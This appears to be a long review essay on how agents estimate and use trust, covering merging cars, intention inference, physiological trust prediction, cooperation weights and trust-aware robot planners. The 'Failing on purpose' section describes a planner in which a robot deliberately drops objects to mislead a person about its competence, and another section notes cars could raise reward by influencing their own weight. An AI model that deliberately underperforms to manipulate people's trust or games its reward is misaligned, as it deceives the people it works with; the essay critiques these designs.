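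The formula has some merit, since speeding up helps if the car wants to merge behind her, and a clear refusal is easier to plan around than hesitation. But it doesn't depend on which gap the car wants. Pan and colleagues also call $p$ the driver's trust in the automated car and use it to weight her payoff in the group's total, so a driver who clearly refuses would count as an almost full partner. Other parts of the system predict her response separately, which may limit the damage. For a car that wants to merge in front, the probability of "backward" alone would be closer to her willingness to yield, though it would still miss a driver who leaves a gap by doing nothing.

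Pan and colleagues had the data to check this directly. They had 36 people fill in a trust questionnaire after each merge in a driving simulator, which gave 21 cases of high trust and 15 of low trust. But they don't report whether $p$ was higher in the high-trust cases. Merges were faster with the trust mechanism than without it, but that could also happen if the score measured decisiveness rather than trust.

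### Bad luck, driving style and bad faith

An accurate record of what a driver did doesn't show why she did it. A driver who accelerates to close a gap may have misjudged the distance, may drive like that with everyone, or may have noticed that automated cars back off and be taking advantage of it. This attribution problem matters because the driver's future behaviour depends on the cause. A misjudgement probably won't happen again, and a driving style will continue whatever the car does, but a driver who exploits caution may stop if the car becomes less cautious.

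Researchers have interpreted the same behaviour in different ways. In a simulation in *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025), an automated car on a ramp speeds up partly to test how others respond. The car behind its chosen gap accelerates half a second later to refuse the merge. The automated car then rates that driver as aggressive and merges in front of a more conservative driver farther back. The TGLD formula would give a high trust value for the same acceleration. Treating the acceleration as a sign of driving style works well in this simulation because the researchers gave the simulated drivers fixed styles, so bad faith wasn't a possible cause.

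Driving style and willingness to cooperate are also hard to measure separately. *An Intention-driven Lane Change Framework Considering Heterogeneous Dynamic Cooperation in Mixed-traffic Environment* (2025) combines a driver's tendency to cooperate with her response to nearby vehicles, and both are higher for conservative drivers. A cautious driver who would brake for anything could therefore look cooperative. An autonomous car could compare how she treats it with how she treats other vehicles, but it rarely has time to do so during a merge.

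The distinction between error and intent has a cleaner mathematical treatment. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, study a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each intended move flips with probability $\varepsilon$. Their agent treats the partner's intention as hidden and the actual move as a noisy observation of it. If the agent's prior probability that the partner means to cooperate is $p$, then after a defection Bayes' rule gives

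$$P(\text{meant to cooperate} \mid \text{defected}) = \frac{p\,\varepsilon}{p\,\varepsilon + (1-p)(1-\varepsilon)}$$

A defection is more likely to be an honest mistake than deliberate exactly when $p > 1 - \varepsilon$, where $p$ is the agent's prior probability that its partner meant to cooperate and $\varepsilon$ is the chance that noise flips an action. With 10% noise, an agent with a prior of 0.95 puts the chance of an honest mistake at 68%, while an agent with a prior of 0.80 puts it at 31%. The agent's interpretation of a defection can therefore depend on the same trust score it is used to update, which can make a run of early bad luck hard to recover from.

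An agent can better tell noise from intentional defection by judging several moves together. Mahadew and Shock derive how many defections in a window an agent should attribute to noise. At 10% noise and a prior of 0.80, the agent should excuse none if it judges a single move, but two out of five if it judges five moves together. Longer windows help only up to a point, because the partner is more likely to have changed its intention during them.

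In simulations, agents using this kind of inference consistently did better against tit for tat than a standard agent did, until the two converged at 25% noise. When two such agents played each other, cooperation collapsed to 25% as noise rose from 10% to 15%. Each agent mistook some accidents for hostility and retaliated, which gave the other real evidence of hostility.

The agents also had the exact noise level, which isn't available to a car on a highway. If the car's designers assume that drivers make mistakes 20% of the time, the car will treat an uncooperative move by a driver with a prior of 0.90 as a mistake, but it won't if they assume 5%.

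### Asking people and measuring their bodies

The evidence so far mostly concerned what the partner does to the agent's task. Questionnaires, body language and physiological signals usually indicate how much a human partner trusts the agent. They can help the agent decide how to behave around her, but they don't directly show whether she will help.

A questionnaire measures the attitude a person is willing to state, but using one in real time interrupts the task. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, participants could report a change in trust at any time, and the simulation paused if they hadn't done so for 45 seconds. Pan and colleagues had drivers pull over to answer. Neither method is practical on a real road, so researchers mostly use questionnaires to train or check estimators that rely on other signals, such as the robot's record in the model by Guo and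 Yang.

In *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures*, Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues (2022) tried to predict self-reported trust from heart rate, skin response and eye movements. In a driving simulator, 59 students played Tetris while the car drove, and they took over when it asked them to. The car missed half of the eight hazards for some students, and half of its eight requests were false alarms for others. The students rated their trust from 0 to 10 every 25 seconds. Misses lowered average trust from 8.0 to 5.6. False alarms made no significant difference, so Ayoub and colleagues left that group out and based the prediction model on the remaining 37 people.

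Their best model sorted ratings into trust (5 or more) and distrust with 81.6% accuracy. Its F1 score, which combines the share of "trust" predictions that were right with the share of trust ratings it identified, was 89.1%. But 1,745 of the 2,229 ratings were in the trust category, so always predicting "trust" would give 78.3% accuracy and an F1 score of 87.8%. The model's 74.8% accuracy on a balanced sample, where guessing gives 50%, is more informative. It shows that the signals carry information, but part of that information may be about stress. A driver whose car fails to warn her of a deer will have a faster pulse whether or not she trusts the car less.

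*Multi-Modal Machine Learning for Early Trust Prediction in Human-AI Interaction* (Shamszare and Choudhury, 2025) used skin response and facial expressions to predict whether each of 60 people would take an AI's advice or a human's in an app about attention deficit disorder. Using data from six to three seconds before the choice, a model combining both signals got ten of 12 test cases right (83%), while always predicting "AI" would have got eight. With so few cases, the result is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 52% to 98%. A model using only facial expressions also got ten right, so it's not clear that the skin sensor added much.

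A robot can, in principle, observe a person's movement without attaching anything to their skin. In *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2025), 14 people held a beaker while a robot arm poured what they believed was a hazardous chemical but was actually coarse salt. They wore motion sensors and, after each new robot motion, said whether they preferred it to their favourite so far. These answers were self-reports of preference, not of a level of trust. The best model predicted them with 84% accuracy from measures such as reaction time, attention to the task and how smoothly the robot moved.

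That figure is probably too high. The experiment produced only 210 comparisons, so Campagna and colleagues added 630 synthetic ones and gave each the majority label of its five nearest real neighbours. They describe doing this before they split the data into training and test sets. If so, many test cases were synthetic and had labels derived from training cases.

The differences between people may be the more useful finding. When paying more attention to the task, one participant tended to prefer the new motion and another the old one. Campagna and colleagues also cite earlier research with conflicting findings on whether uneasy people move away from a robot or freeze. An agent that interpreted everyone's body language by the same rule would conclude the opposite of the truth about some people, so it would need time to learn each person's habits.

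*Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation* (Kaneko and Yamada, 2024) reports the highest accuracies, for predicting over-trust or under-trust one step ahead. They inferred both from behaviour, not from self-reports. For example, they count a person as over-trusting the AI if she leaves it a task she would do better herself. Their method, dynamic structural equation modelling (SEM), links measured variables to a hidden one, here trust, through a diagram of assumed causes that extends over time.

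In the first task, 194 people online decided at each of 30 checkpoints whether to let a drone's AI look for potholes or do it themselves. The AI was good for the first 15 checkpoints and poor for the rest. The model's accuracy was 90%, compared with 57% to 59% for standard time-series methods. All its predictions of over-trust were right, but it missed 28% of over-trust cases. In the second task, 49 people watched dashcam videos that they believed came from an automated car and pressed a key when they wanted to intervene. Kaneko and Yamada give the model's accuracy on this task as 99% in their abstract and 97.8% in their results, compared with 83% to 85% for the standard methods.

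These numbers are less impressive than they look. Kaneko and Yamada's procedure was to keep improving the diagram until its accuracy reached 90%, and they tested it on the same drone data they had used to fit it. The driving task is a better test because they reused the diagram on new people. But the label depends on how well the AI performs, how well the person performs and whether she relies on the AI. All three are also variables in the model, so predicting the label is much easier than predicting a hidden attitude.

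### Reports from teammates

An agent can also learn about a partner from others who have worked with it. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, model this for teams with several people and several robots. For a person's own experience, they use the same kind of count as Guo and Yang, with a good total $a$ and a bad total $b$. When a teammate reports her trust in a robot, the listener compares it with his own. If the teammate's trust $T_y$ is higher than his trust $T_x$, his good total becomes

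$$a' = a + \hat{s}\,w\,(T_y - T_x)$$

where $w$ is his trust in the teammate and $\hat{s}$ is how strongly he responds to good reports. If her trust is lower, the bad total grows in the same way, with its own gain.

Suppose both totals are 5, so his trust in the robot is 0.5, and $\hat{s}$ is 10. A report of 0.9 from a teammate he trusts at 0.8 raises his trust in the robot to 0.62. The same report from a teammate he trusts at 0.2 raises it to only 0.54.

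Guo and colleagues tested the model with 15 pairs of people who looked for threats with the help of two drones, one 90% accurate and the other 60%. In each of 15 sessions, each person worked with one drone, rated their trust in it, and told their partner the rating. Both then rated their trust in the drone they hadn't used. Measured against these self-reported ratings, the model's error was 0.057 for the better drone and 0.082 for the worse one, compared with 0.085 and 0.107 for a version that ignored partners' reports.

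People probably consider what their teammates say, so the direction of this result is easy to believe. Its size is less certain because Guo and colleagues fitted the model to the same ratings they used to measure the error. The model also had six parameters for each person and drone, compared with four in the simpler version, and the extra parameters alone would have produced some of the improvement.

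The formula also treats reports differently from ordinary evidence. If a teammate agrees exactly with the listener, his trust stays the same, although a second independent opinion should make him more certain. If she repeats her report of 0.9 without seeing anything new, his trust rises again, from 0.62 to 0.68. Two teammates could also pass the same evidence back and forth and count it each time.

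Guo and colleagues assume that teammates report truthfully, which was reasonable in their experiment because the bonus depended on the pair's joint performance. A rival could gain from a false report, and the factor $w$ protects the listener only if he already distrusts the liar.

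## How trust sets the weight an agent gives to others

A trust score affects what an agent does only through a rule that connects the two. The older kind of rule sets a cooperation threshold, $\tau$, and the agent cooperates only with partners it trusts enough to meet it. A newer kind uses trust to set a cooperation weight, $\lambda$, the share of the agent's objective that goes to others' outcomes instead of its own. The merging cars of Pan and colleagues use both.

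### Marsh's threshold

Marsh (1994), in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, has an agent compare the trust it has in a partner with the trust that the situation calls for. The agent cooperates if

$$U \times I \times \hat{T} \;>\; \frac{\text{risk}}{\text{competence} + \hat{T}} \times I$$

Here $\hat{T}$ is the agent's estimate of its general trust in the partner, which ranges from −1 (complete distrust) to just under 1. $U$ is what the agent expects to gain, and $I$ is how important the situation is to it. The risk and the partner's competence are also the agent's estimates.

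Suppose the expected gain is 0.8, the partner's competence is 0.7 and the risk is 0.5. The agent then cooperates once $\hat{T}$ exceeds 0.51. If the risk rises to 0.7, $\hat{T}$ must exceed 0.65. This follows Gambetta's argument that people need more trust when misplacing it would do them more harm.

Whether an agent cooperates also depends on its temperament. Suppose it remembers trust values of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 for the same partner. Marsh's "optimist" uses the highest value and cooperates at both levels of risk. The "realist" uses the mean and cooperates only at the lower risk, while the "pessimist" uses the lowest value and refuses at both.

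The formula has problems, and Marsh lists several of them. Two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, so an agent can end up cooperating with someone it distrusts in a situation it expects to lose from. The threshold is infinite when distrust exactly cancels competence. Marsh also discusses whether importance should raise the threshold, because the job must be done well, or lower it, because the job must get done at all. But $I$ multiplies both sides and cancels out, so it usually makes no difference. (It does matter with a stranger, whose competence Marsh estimates partly from $I$.)

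The core idea can be understood without the formula. *And so, to Calculations*, a chapter of an online textbook on trust, expresses it as two questions: how much trust you have and how much you need.

### Fixed weights

A threshold settles whether to cooperate but not how much to give up, which should depend on what the partner stands to gain. A weight handles this by changing the agent's objective to

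$$(1-\lambda)\times\text{own reward} + \lambda\times\text{others' reward}$$

Psychologists describe the same trade-off as an angle, called social value orientation. An agent with angle $\varphi$ maximises its own reward times $\cos\varphi$ plus others' reward times $\sin\varphi$. Multiplying an objective by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best, so the angle corresponds to a weight of

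$$\lambda = \frac{\sin\varphi}{\sin\varphi+\cos\varphi}$$

An angle of 0° is selfish, 45° gives $\lambda = 0.5$, and at 90° the agent ignores its own reward completely.

Poots (2024), in *RACE-SM*, trained simulated cars to merge from a ramp with each of these three angles and tested each in 100 merges. At least one vehicle braked hard in 9% of merges at 0°, 2% at 45° and 7% at 90°. The selfish car (0°) tended to cut in front of faster vehicles. The selfless car (90°) paid too little attention to the vehicle ahead, and it was the one braking in four of its seven hard-braking merges. With 100 merges per angle, the difference between two such merges and seven could be chance, but the explanation makes sense, and it suggests that a car that doesn't care about its own progress or comfort isn't necessarily good for the people around it.

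In *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020), McKee and colleagues instead treat the angle as a target for how rewards divide between the agent and the group, and penalise the agent for missing it. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) describes both the target and the weighted sum, which can lead to opposite choices. Suppose an agent with an angle of 45° can get 5 for itself and 5 for its partner, or 4 for itself and 10 for its partner. An agent that maximises the weighted sum takes the second option because the total is higher, while an agent with a target takes the first because the split is even.

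*Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) gives different agents different angles, and *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines altruism with a preference for fairness. But these are still fixed-weight agents, whose concern for others doesn't depend on how those others behave. Their actions can still vary. Poots's car observes gaps and speeds, so it can merge differently when a driver makes room, but it can't give a driver less weight for having blocked it before.

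### How Trust-MARL sets the weight

Pan and colleagues make $\lambda$ depend on trust. Each automated car's reward is

$$R = (1-\lambda)\,R^{\text{self}} + \lambda\,R^{\text{coop}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{T-\tau}{1-\tau}$$

where $\lambda$ stays at 0 if the trust score $T$ is below $\tau$. The self-interested part covers the safety, comfort and speed terms from the merge example. The cooperative part is an average of those same terms for every vehicle within 100 metres, with more trusted vehicles counting for more. Trust starts at 0.5, the update rate is 0.6 and $\tau$ is 0.4.

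Suppose a car could yield to one other driver, which would cost it 2 seconds and save her 6. Yielding is worth it if

$$-2(1-\lambda) + 6\lambda > 0$$

so $\lambda$ must exceed 0.25, which means $T$ must exceed 0.55. (The actual reward uses speeds and jerks, not seconds, but the trade-off is the same.) The next table shows how much she would have to save, at different levels of trust, for the car to give up 2 seconds.

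| Trust score | $\lambda$ | She must save more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 or less | 0 | (the car never yields) |
| 0.50 (a stranger) | 0.17 | 10 seconds |
| 0.55 | 0.25 | 6 seconds |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 2 seconds |
| 0.80 (after one good act) | 0.67 | 1 second |
| 0.92 (after two good acts) | 0.87 | 0.3 seconds |

Above a trust score of 0.7, the car gives the other driver's time more weight than its own. After two good acts, it would lose 2 seconds to save her a third of a second, which makes the two of them slower in total. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) point out in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* that an agent with a weight of at most 0.5 will lower its own payoff only when that increases the sum of payoffs, and they keep to that limit in their experiments. Capping $\lambda$ at 0.5 would be an easy change to Trust-MARL, and I see no reason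 in the merging task to go higher.

The car gives a stranger a weight of one sixth, which means that the stranger's outcome counts a fifth as much as the car's own. This happens to match the simulated human drivers, whose lane-changing rule has a politeness factor of 0.2, so they also count a following vehicle's gain or loss in acceleration a fifth as much as their own. But the simulated humans' politeness never changes, while the automated cars adjust their weights.

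Trust also determines which game the car plays when it considers changing lanes. When trust is at or above $\tau$, the game is cooperative, and the car looks for the action with the best joint payoff for itself and the vehicle behind. Below $\tau$, it estimates how likely the other vehicle is to accelerate, keep its speed, slow down or change lanes, and then takes the action with the best expected payoff for itself.

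Pan and colleagues apply this rule to human drivers as well as automated cars. However, they write that a cooperative game forms only after another automated car has replied to an invitation. A human driver can't reply, so it isn't clear that a car could ever play the cooperative game with her, however much it trusted her.

### The last act decides the game

With these settings, the choice of game depends only on the partner's most recent act. The update is

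$$T' = 0.4\,T + 0.6\,\delta$$

The score starts at 0.5, above the threshold of 0.4, so the game is cooperative before any act. It is also cooperative after a good act ($\delta = 1$), because the new score is at least 0.6. After a bad act ($\delta = 0$), the new score is $0.4\,T$, where $T$ is the score before the act. Ignoring rounding error, $T$ is always below 1, because it starts at 0.5 and each good act closes only 60% of the remaining distance to 1. The new score is therefore below 0.4, and the game is non-cooperative.

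The car therefore plays tit for tat. Pan and colleagues say trust depends on both past interactions and live observation, but past interactions do not affect this decision.

The same argument works whenever $\tau$ lies between $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the update rate. At $\alpha = 0.6$, this range runs from 0.4 to 0.6, so raising $\tau$ from 0.4 to 0.5 to make the car more cautious would not change which games it chose. The published settings are at the edge of the range, though. With an update rate of 0.5 and the original threshold of 0.4, one bad act would not push a partner with a score of 0.8 or more below the threshold.

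History has a limited effect on $\lambda$. After a bad act, $\lambda$ is always 0. After a good act, it is between one third and 1, depending on what came before. For three good acts, a bad one and another good one, the values are 0.67, 0.87, 0.95, 0 and 0.59. In the example with 2 and 6 seconds, the car yields after any good act but not after a bad one. After the first encounter, earlier acts can change the decision only if the other driver would save less than twice what the car would lose.

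This makes the system easy to exploit. A driver who has blocked the car a hundred times and then makes room once gets a weight of 0.33, twice what a stranger gets. A driver who alternates between helping and blocking gets about 0.52 after every helpful act. Pan and colleagues include deceptive agents that exploit the trust mechanism among their open problems.

Errors are harmful too. The cars exchange information ten times a second, and if they also update trust at that rate, misreading a single exchange would switch the game.

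### One weight for several partners

The car keeps a separate trust score for each vehicle but has only one $\lambda$, and Pan and colleagues don't explain which score goes into the formula when several vehicles are nearby. Suppose the car's trust scores for two neighbours are 0.9 and 0.3. The average score gives a $\lambda$ of 0.33, the lowest gives 0, and the highest gives 0.83. The natural reading is that $\lambda$ comes from whichever vehicle the car is currently interacting with, but then the weight for everyone nearby depends on that one vehicle.

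In the cooperative part of the reward, the car divides by its total trust in all its neighbours, so only relative trust matters. Two neighbours with trust scores of 0.9 count exactly as much as two at 0.1, and a single neighbour's score cancels out. The overall level of trust can affect the reward only through $\lambda$.

As a result, a driver the car distrusts can gain weight when a trusted driver is nearby. If their trust scores are 0.3 and 0.9, the distrusted driver gets a quarter of the cooperative part of the car's objective. If $\lambda$ comes from the trusted driver, the distrusted driver's share of the whole objective is 0.21, which is more than the 0.17 given to the car's own outcome. Without the trusted driver, she would get no weight, because her score is below the threshold.

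Dividing by total trust stops the cooperative part from growing with the number of vehicles nearby, but it also reduces the weight of each one. If the driver who would save 6 seconds is one of four equally trusted neighbours, and yielding doesn't affect the others, her gain counts as only 1.5 seconds. The car then needs a trust score above 0.74 to yield, compared with 0.55 when she was the only neighbour.

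A separate weight for each partner would avoid most of this. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2018) defines such a weight for two-player games. It multiplies the partner's reward by an "attitude" between 0 and 1 and adds the result to the agent's own reward. If an agent had a weight like this for each of several neighbours, its weight for one driver could fall to zero without changing anything for the rest.

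### What remains of trust after training

The car uses its reward only to learn. After training, its policy chooses actions based on what the car observes, so $\lambda$ can affect its driving only if the policy has learned to respond to trust. But the observations Pan and colleagues list cover only the car's own motion and route and the traffic around it, not trust scores.

The car could still infer something similar to the trust score. An LSTM gives its policy a summary of the last several observations, which show some of the behaviour that changed the score. The effect of older acts on the score fades so quickly that a short history could be enough.

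If the network doesn't learn this, it can't distinguish situations with a high $\lambda$ from those with a low one. Training then favours whatever works best on average. For a single decision, that is what an agent with a fixed weight equal to the average $\lambda$ would do, because the reward is linear in $\lambda$. Trust would affect the trained car only through the choice of game, which would depend on the last act, as in tit-for-tat.

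Pan and colleagues don't report a test that would separate these possibilities. One such test would compare how a trained car drives in the same traffic after a friendly history and after an unfriendly one, with the game held constant. A simpler fix is to include the trust score in the observations, so that the policy can learn what to do at each level of trust.

Wang and colleagues get around the problem in another way. They train a cooperative policy $\pi_c$ and a selfish policy $\pi_d$ in advance, by varying how much each player's reward counts. During play, a network estimates how cooperative the partner is from its recent moves. The agent smooths that estimate with a running average, adds a little generosity, and uses the result $w$ to mix the two policies:

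$$\pi = w\,\pi_c + (1-w)\,\pi_d$$

The partner's behaviour affects how the agent acts directly, with no reward involved. In two fruit-collecting games, Wang and colleagues paired the agent with an opponent that switched between cooperating and defecting. The agent earned more than it would have by always cooperating, and the two players together earned more than if the agent had always defected. The agent did worse when the opponent switched quickly, because it needed several episodes to notice a change.

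The method would need care on a road because the formula mixes probabilities of actions, not the actions themselves. If the cooperative policy brakes and the selfish one accelerates, an agent with $w = 0.5$ brakes or accelerates with equal probability at every step. These random choices may average out when the task is collecting fruit, but in a merge they could be worse than following either policy alone.

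### Whether an agent gains by caring more

If $\lambda$ can change, an agent might raise its reward by influencing it, and in Trust-MARL this is possible without driving any better. All the terms in the reward are penalties. Suppose a car is 10 metres per second below its desired speed, for a reward of −10, and its only neighbour has a reward of −2. With a $\lambda$ of 0.25 the car's total is −8, and with a $\lambda$ of 0.75 it is −4, although neither vehicle is moving any faster. The car can't set $\lambda$ itself, but it can affect which vehicles it spends time near and whether their acts count as helpful. It is unknown whether trained cars learn to do this, but the possibility means that a higher total reward isn't good evidence of better driving when $\lambda$ varies.

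It is harder for an agent to improve its own real outcomes by caring more about others. If nobody reacts to the change, it can only lose. Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, show when it can win. Their players use the same weighted objective, know each other's weights, and play the one-shot equilibrium that follows from them. Two levels of $\lambda$ matter in the prisoner's dilemma. A player won't exploit a cooperator if its weight is above

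$$\frac{\text{temptation}-\text{reward}}{\text{temptation}-\text{sucker's payoff}}$$

and it will cooperate even with a defector if its weight is above

$$\frac{\text{punishment}-\text{sucker's payoff}}{\text{temptation}-\text{sucker's payoff}}$$

With the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent needs a weight of 0.4 to cooperate with a cooperator and 0.2 to cooperate with a defector. Any partner who cooperates with cooperators will therefore cooperate with defectors too, so a player gains nothing by cooperating. But if the reward for mutual cooperation is 4.5 instead of 3, the weight needed to cooperate with a cooperator falls to 0.1. A partner with a weight of 0.15 now cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors. A selfish player gets 1 from this partner, while a player with a weight of 0.25, who always cooperates, gets 4.5.

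Peysakhovich and Lerer report a related result for learning agents in generalised stag hunts, where cooperating is the best choice as long as the partner also cooperates. In these games, an agent can raise its own expected payoff by giving the partner's reward more weight. They caution that this can backfire in games with a different structure.

Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, assumes the opposite, that an agent's payoff falls as its own weight rises. Baumann leaves the proof for later, and the example with 4.5 contradicts the assumption if partners respond to each other's weights. Baumann's proposal, "gradual tit for tat", is sensible either way. An agent estimates its partner's weight and sets its own to the same value, plus a small bonus to give the partner the benefit of the doubt. Baumann describes experiments that could test this but doesn't run them.

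Estimating how much weight a partner gives to another agent is different from scoring whether the partner's actions helped. A driver who moves out of the way because she is about to take an exit has helped the merging car, so her trust score goes up. But she would have done the same if she didn't care about the car at all, so the estimate of the weight she gives it should hardly change.

These arguments for caring more hold only if the partner reacts to how the agent treats them. A real driver can't observe a car's $\lambda$, but she may notice that the car is considerate. The simulated drivers in Trust-MARL respond to the car's position and speed, but their politeness is fixed at 0.2, so the car can't earn their goodwill.

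### Using trust only to predict

It isn't obvious that trust should set $\lambda$. A driver's 6 seconds are worth just as much even if she once closed a gap. Giving her time less weight makes sense as an incentive, if she notices, or as protection against someone who takes advantage of generosity, but neither reason is very strong in a brief merge between strangers. A car could instead keep a fixed weight and use trust to predict what she will do.

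Agents can also use trust scores in other ways. An agent can choose its partners by trust, as Di Rienzo and colleagues' food-collecting agents did when deciding whom to communicate with. A car can keep a larger safety margin around vehicles it trusts less, which protects it from a bad prediction without changing the weight it gives to others' outcomes. Trust can also limit exploration, so that a learning agent tries unfamiliar actions only around partners it expects to cope with them.

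## Planning around the person's trust in the agent

So far, the agent has mostly been the trustor. An agent can also be the trustee and plan around its estimate of how much a person trusts it. It can influence her trust too, because her trust changes as she watches it succeed or fail.

In one study from *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), people stopped a robot arm from moving a wine glass that it could have moved safely. The researchers built a planner that treats the task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard way to plan when part of the situation is hidden. They call the model a trust-POMDP because the hidden part is the person's trust.

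### Clearing a table

The robot and a person clear three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. At each step the robot reaches for an object, and the person either leaves it alone or takes over. The team earns these points:

| | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person takes over | 0 | 0 | 0 |

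If the robot's chance of success with the glass is $p$, leaving the robot alone is worth $3p - 9(1-p)$ points on average, which is positive when $p$ is above 0.75. For the can, the average is $2p - 4(1-p)$, which is positive when $p$ is above 0.67. A sealed bottle can fall without harm, so leaving the robot alone with a bottle is always the better choice.

Someone who puts the robot's chances at 60% should therefore take over the glass and the can but not the bottles. When she takes over, she doesn't find out whether the robot would have succeeded. In Chen and colleagues' data, people's trust stayed about the same or dropped slightly after they took over. The robot can show her what it can do by starting with the bottles instead of the glass.

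To plan this, the robot needs a rule for how trust changes. Chen and colleagues use a linear rule with random noise:

$$T' = a_e\,T + c_e + \text{noise}$$

Here $T$ is the person's trust on a scale from 1 to 7, and the noise is normally distributed. The numbers $a_e$ and $c_e$ depend on what just happened, such as the robot succeeding with a bottle or the person taking over the glass. The earlier running average is a special case of this rule with no noise.

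The robot also needs to predict what the person will do. In the model, her trust determines her estimate $b$ of the robot's chance with each object. The probability that she leaves the robot alone is then

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}, \qquad x = b\,r_{\text{success}} + (1-b)\,r_{\text{failure}}$$

where $x$ is the number of points she expects from leaving it alone. With the glass, she leaves it alone 14% of the time if $b$ is 0.6, half the time if it is 0.75, and 86% of the time if it is 0.9. The formula fits bottles less well. Since $x$ can't exceed 1 for a bottle, even someone who is certain the robot will succeed takes over 27% of the time, compared with 5% for the glass.

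The planner keeps a probability for each level of trust and updates these probabilities after every step. Suppose two levels are equally likely at first: the person gives the agent either a 0.6 or a 0.9 chance of succeeding with any object. If she then lets the agent handle the glass without intervening, the probability of the higher level rises from 50% to 86%. With the can it rises to 67%. With a bottle it rises only to 52%, because she would act much the same at either level, so bottles are poor for measuring trust even though they are good for building it. The planner picks the action with the highest expected total reward over the whole task, which includes the effect of each action on her later decisions.

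Chen and colleagues fitted these rules to 222 usable records from people who did the task online with videos of the robot. The participants chose whether to take over and rated their trust after each object. The model in which trust affects behaviour fitted their choices better than one in which it doesn't (log-likelihood −153.4 versus −156.4). But it has at least three more parameters if each kind of object has its own set. The Akaike criterion, a common correction, subtracts one unit of log-likelihood for each extra parameter, which makes the result roughly a tie.

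*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) uses a coarser model, in which hidden trust is either high or low. The model predicts whether a person will let a robot make a delivery alone, partly from the message the robot displays after a failure.

### Tests with a robot that never failed

Chen and colleagues compared their trust-POMDP planner with a "myopic" one that assumed the person's trust in the robot never changes. The myopic robot went for the most valuable objects first: the glass, then the can, then the bottles. The trust-POMDP robot started with the bottles and left the glass until last. The robot always succeeded in both conditions, so the team lost points whenever the person took over.

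In the online test, with 201 participants, people took over the can 54% less often and the glass 31% less often with the trust-POMDP robot. In the test with a real robot and 20 participants, ten in each condition, nobody took over the can from the trust-POMDP robot, and 71% fewer people took over the glass, which corresponds to two people instead of seven. The team's total reward was significantly higher with the trust-POMDP robot in both tests. The test statistics imply a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations online and 1.5 with the real robot.

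These results are good evidence for starting with low-risk objects but weaker evidence for tracking trust. A robot that always went from bottles to can to glass, with no model of the person, might have done just as well, and Chen and colleagues didn't test one. Average trust over the task also didn't differ significantly between the two conditions. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because early successes raise trust more than later ones, so people who let the myopic robot take the glass first gained a lot of trust at once. That could be right, and their account depends on trust at the moment when the robot reaches for the glass rather than on average trust. But a comparison with a fixed cautious order would have been more convincing.

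### Failing on purpose

The robot in these tests deserved complete trust. Chen and colleagues also computed what the planner would do with a robot that drops the glass 90% of the time. Letting this robot move the glass scores $0.1 \times 3 - 0.9 \times 9 = -7.8$ points on average, so the team does better if the person takes over. The planner therefore starts with the glass, because the person is most likely to take over before she has seen the robot succeed at anything.

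Chen and colleagues then let the robot fail deliberately with any object and cut the reward for a bottle from 1 point to 0.3. In the new plan, the robot reaches for the can first to find out how much the person trusts it. It chooses the can because her reaction to it reveals more than her reaction to a bottle, and a mistake carries a smaller penalty than with the glass. If she takes over, her trust is already low and the robot goes on to the glass. If she doesn't, the robot drops the bottles on purpose to lower her trust before reaching for the glass.

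Dropping three bottles loses the robot at most 0.9 points. The penalty for a broken glass is so large that the robot gains 0.078 points for every percentage point it adds to the chance of a takeover. Deliberate failure therefore gains more than it loses if it makes a takeover at least 12 percentage points more likely. With the original reward of 1 point per bottle, it would have to add 38 percentage points, which is presumably why Chen and colleagues lowered the reward.

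The robot's deliberate failures were never tested with people. In 10,000 simulated runs, the plan scored −1.36 on average, compared with −1.65 for a planner that maximised trust. The difference is statistically significant, but with so many runs even a tiny difference would be, and this one is only about 0.06 standard deviations. Chen and colleagues also don't compare the plan with one that maximises points without deliberate failures, so it isn't clear how much dropping bottles on purpose contributes to the score.

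Chen and colleagues justify the approach by noting that their robot arm couldn't talk, but that is a reason to give it a warning light. A light could show the person that the glass is the problem, whereas dropping bottles misleads her about the bottles, which the robot handles well. The plan works in the model only because the model represents her trust in the whole robot as a single number. They list this as a limitation, and it matters most here, because a person who distinguished between objects could conclude that the robot is bad at bottles and still let it handle the glass.

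The effect might not last either. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed people videos of a robot picking up and placing objects. After each video, participants bet money on the robot or on a coin toss. Slips, freezes and mistakes about what to pick up or where to put it affected the robot's perceived reliability differently, but later successes restored it without any apology or explanation. Chen and colleagues' robot would reach for the glass straight after the bottles, so a later recovery of trust wouldn't matter there. In a longer collaboration, a robot might have to fail repeatedly to keep trust low.

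### Advice to someone who does the opposite

A planner's behaviour depends heavily on its assumptions about what people do when they don't trust it. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) compares two such assumptions in simulation. A robot scans 15 sites for threats and advises a person whether to put on heavy protective gear before entering each one. She follows the advice with a probability equal to her trust. Otherwise, in the "disuse" model she uses her own judgement, and in the "reverse psychology" model she does the opposite of what the robot advises.

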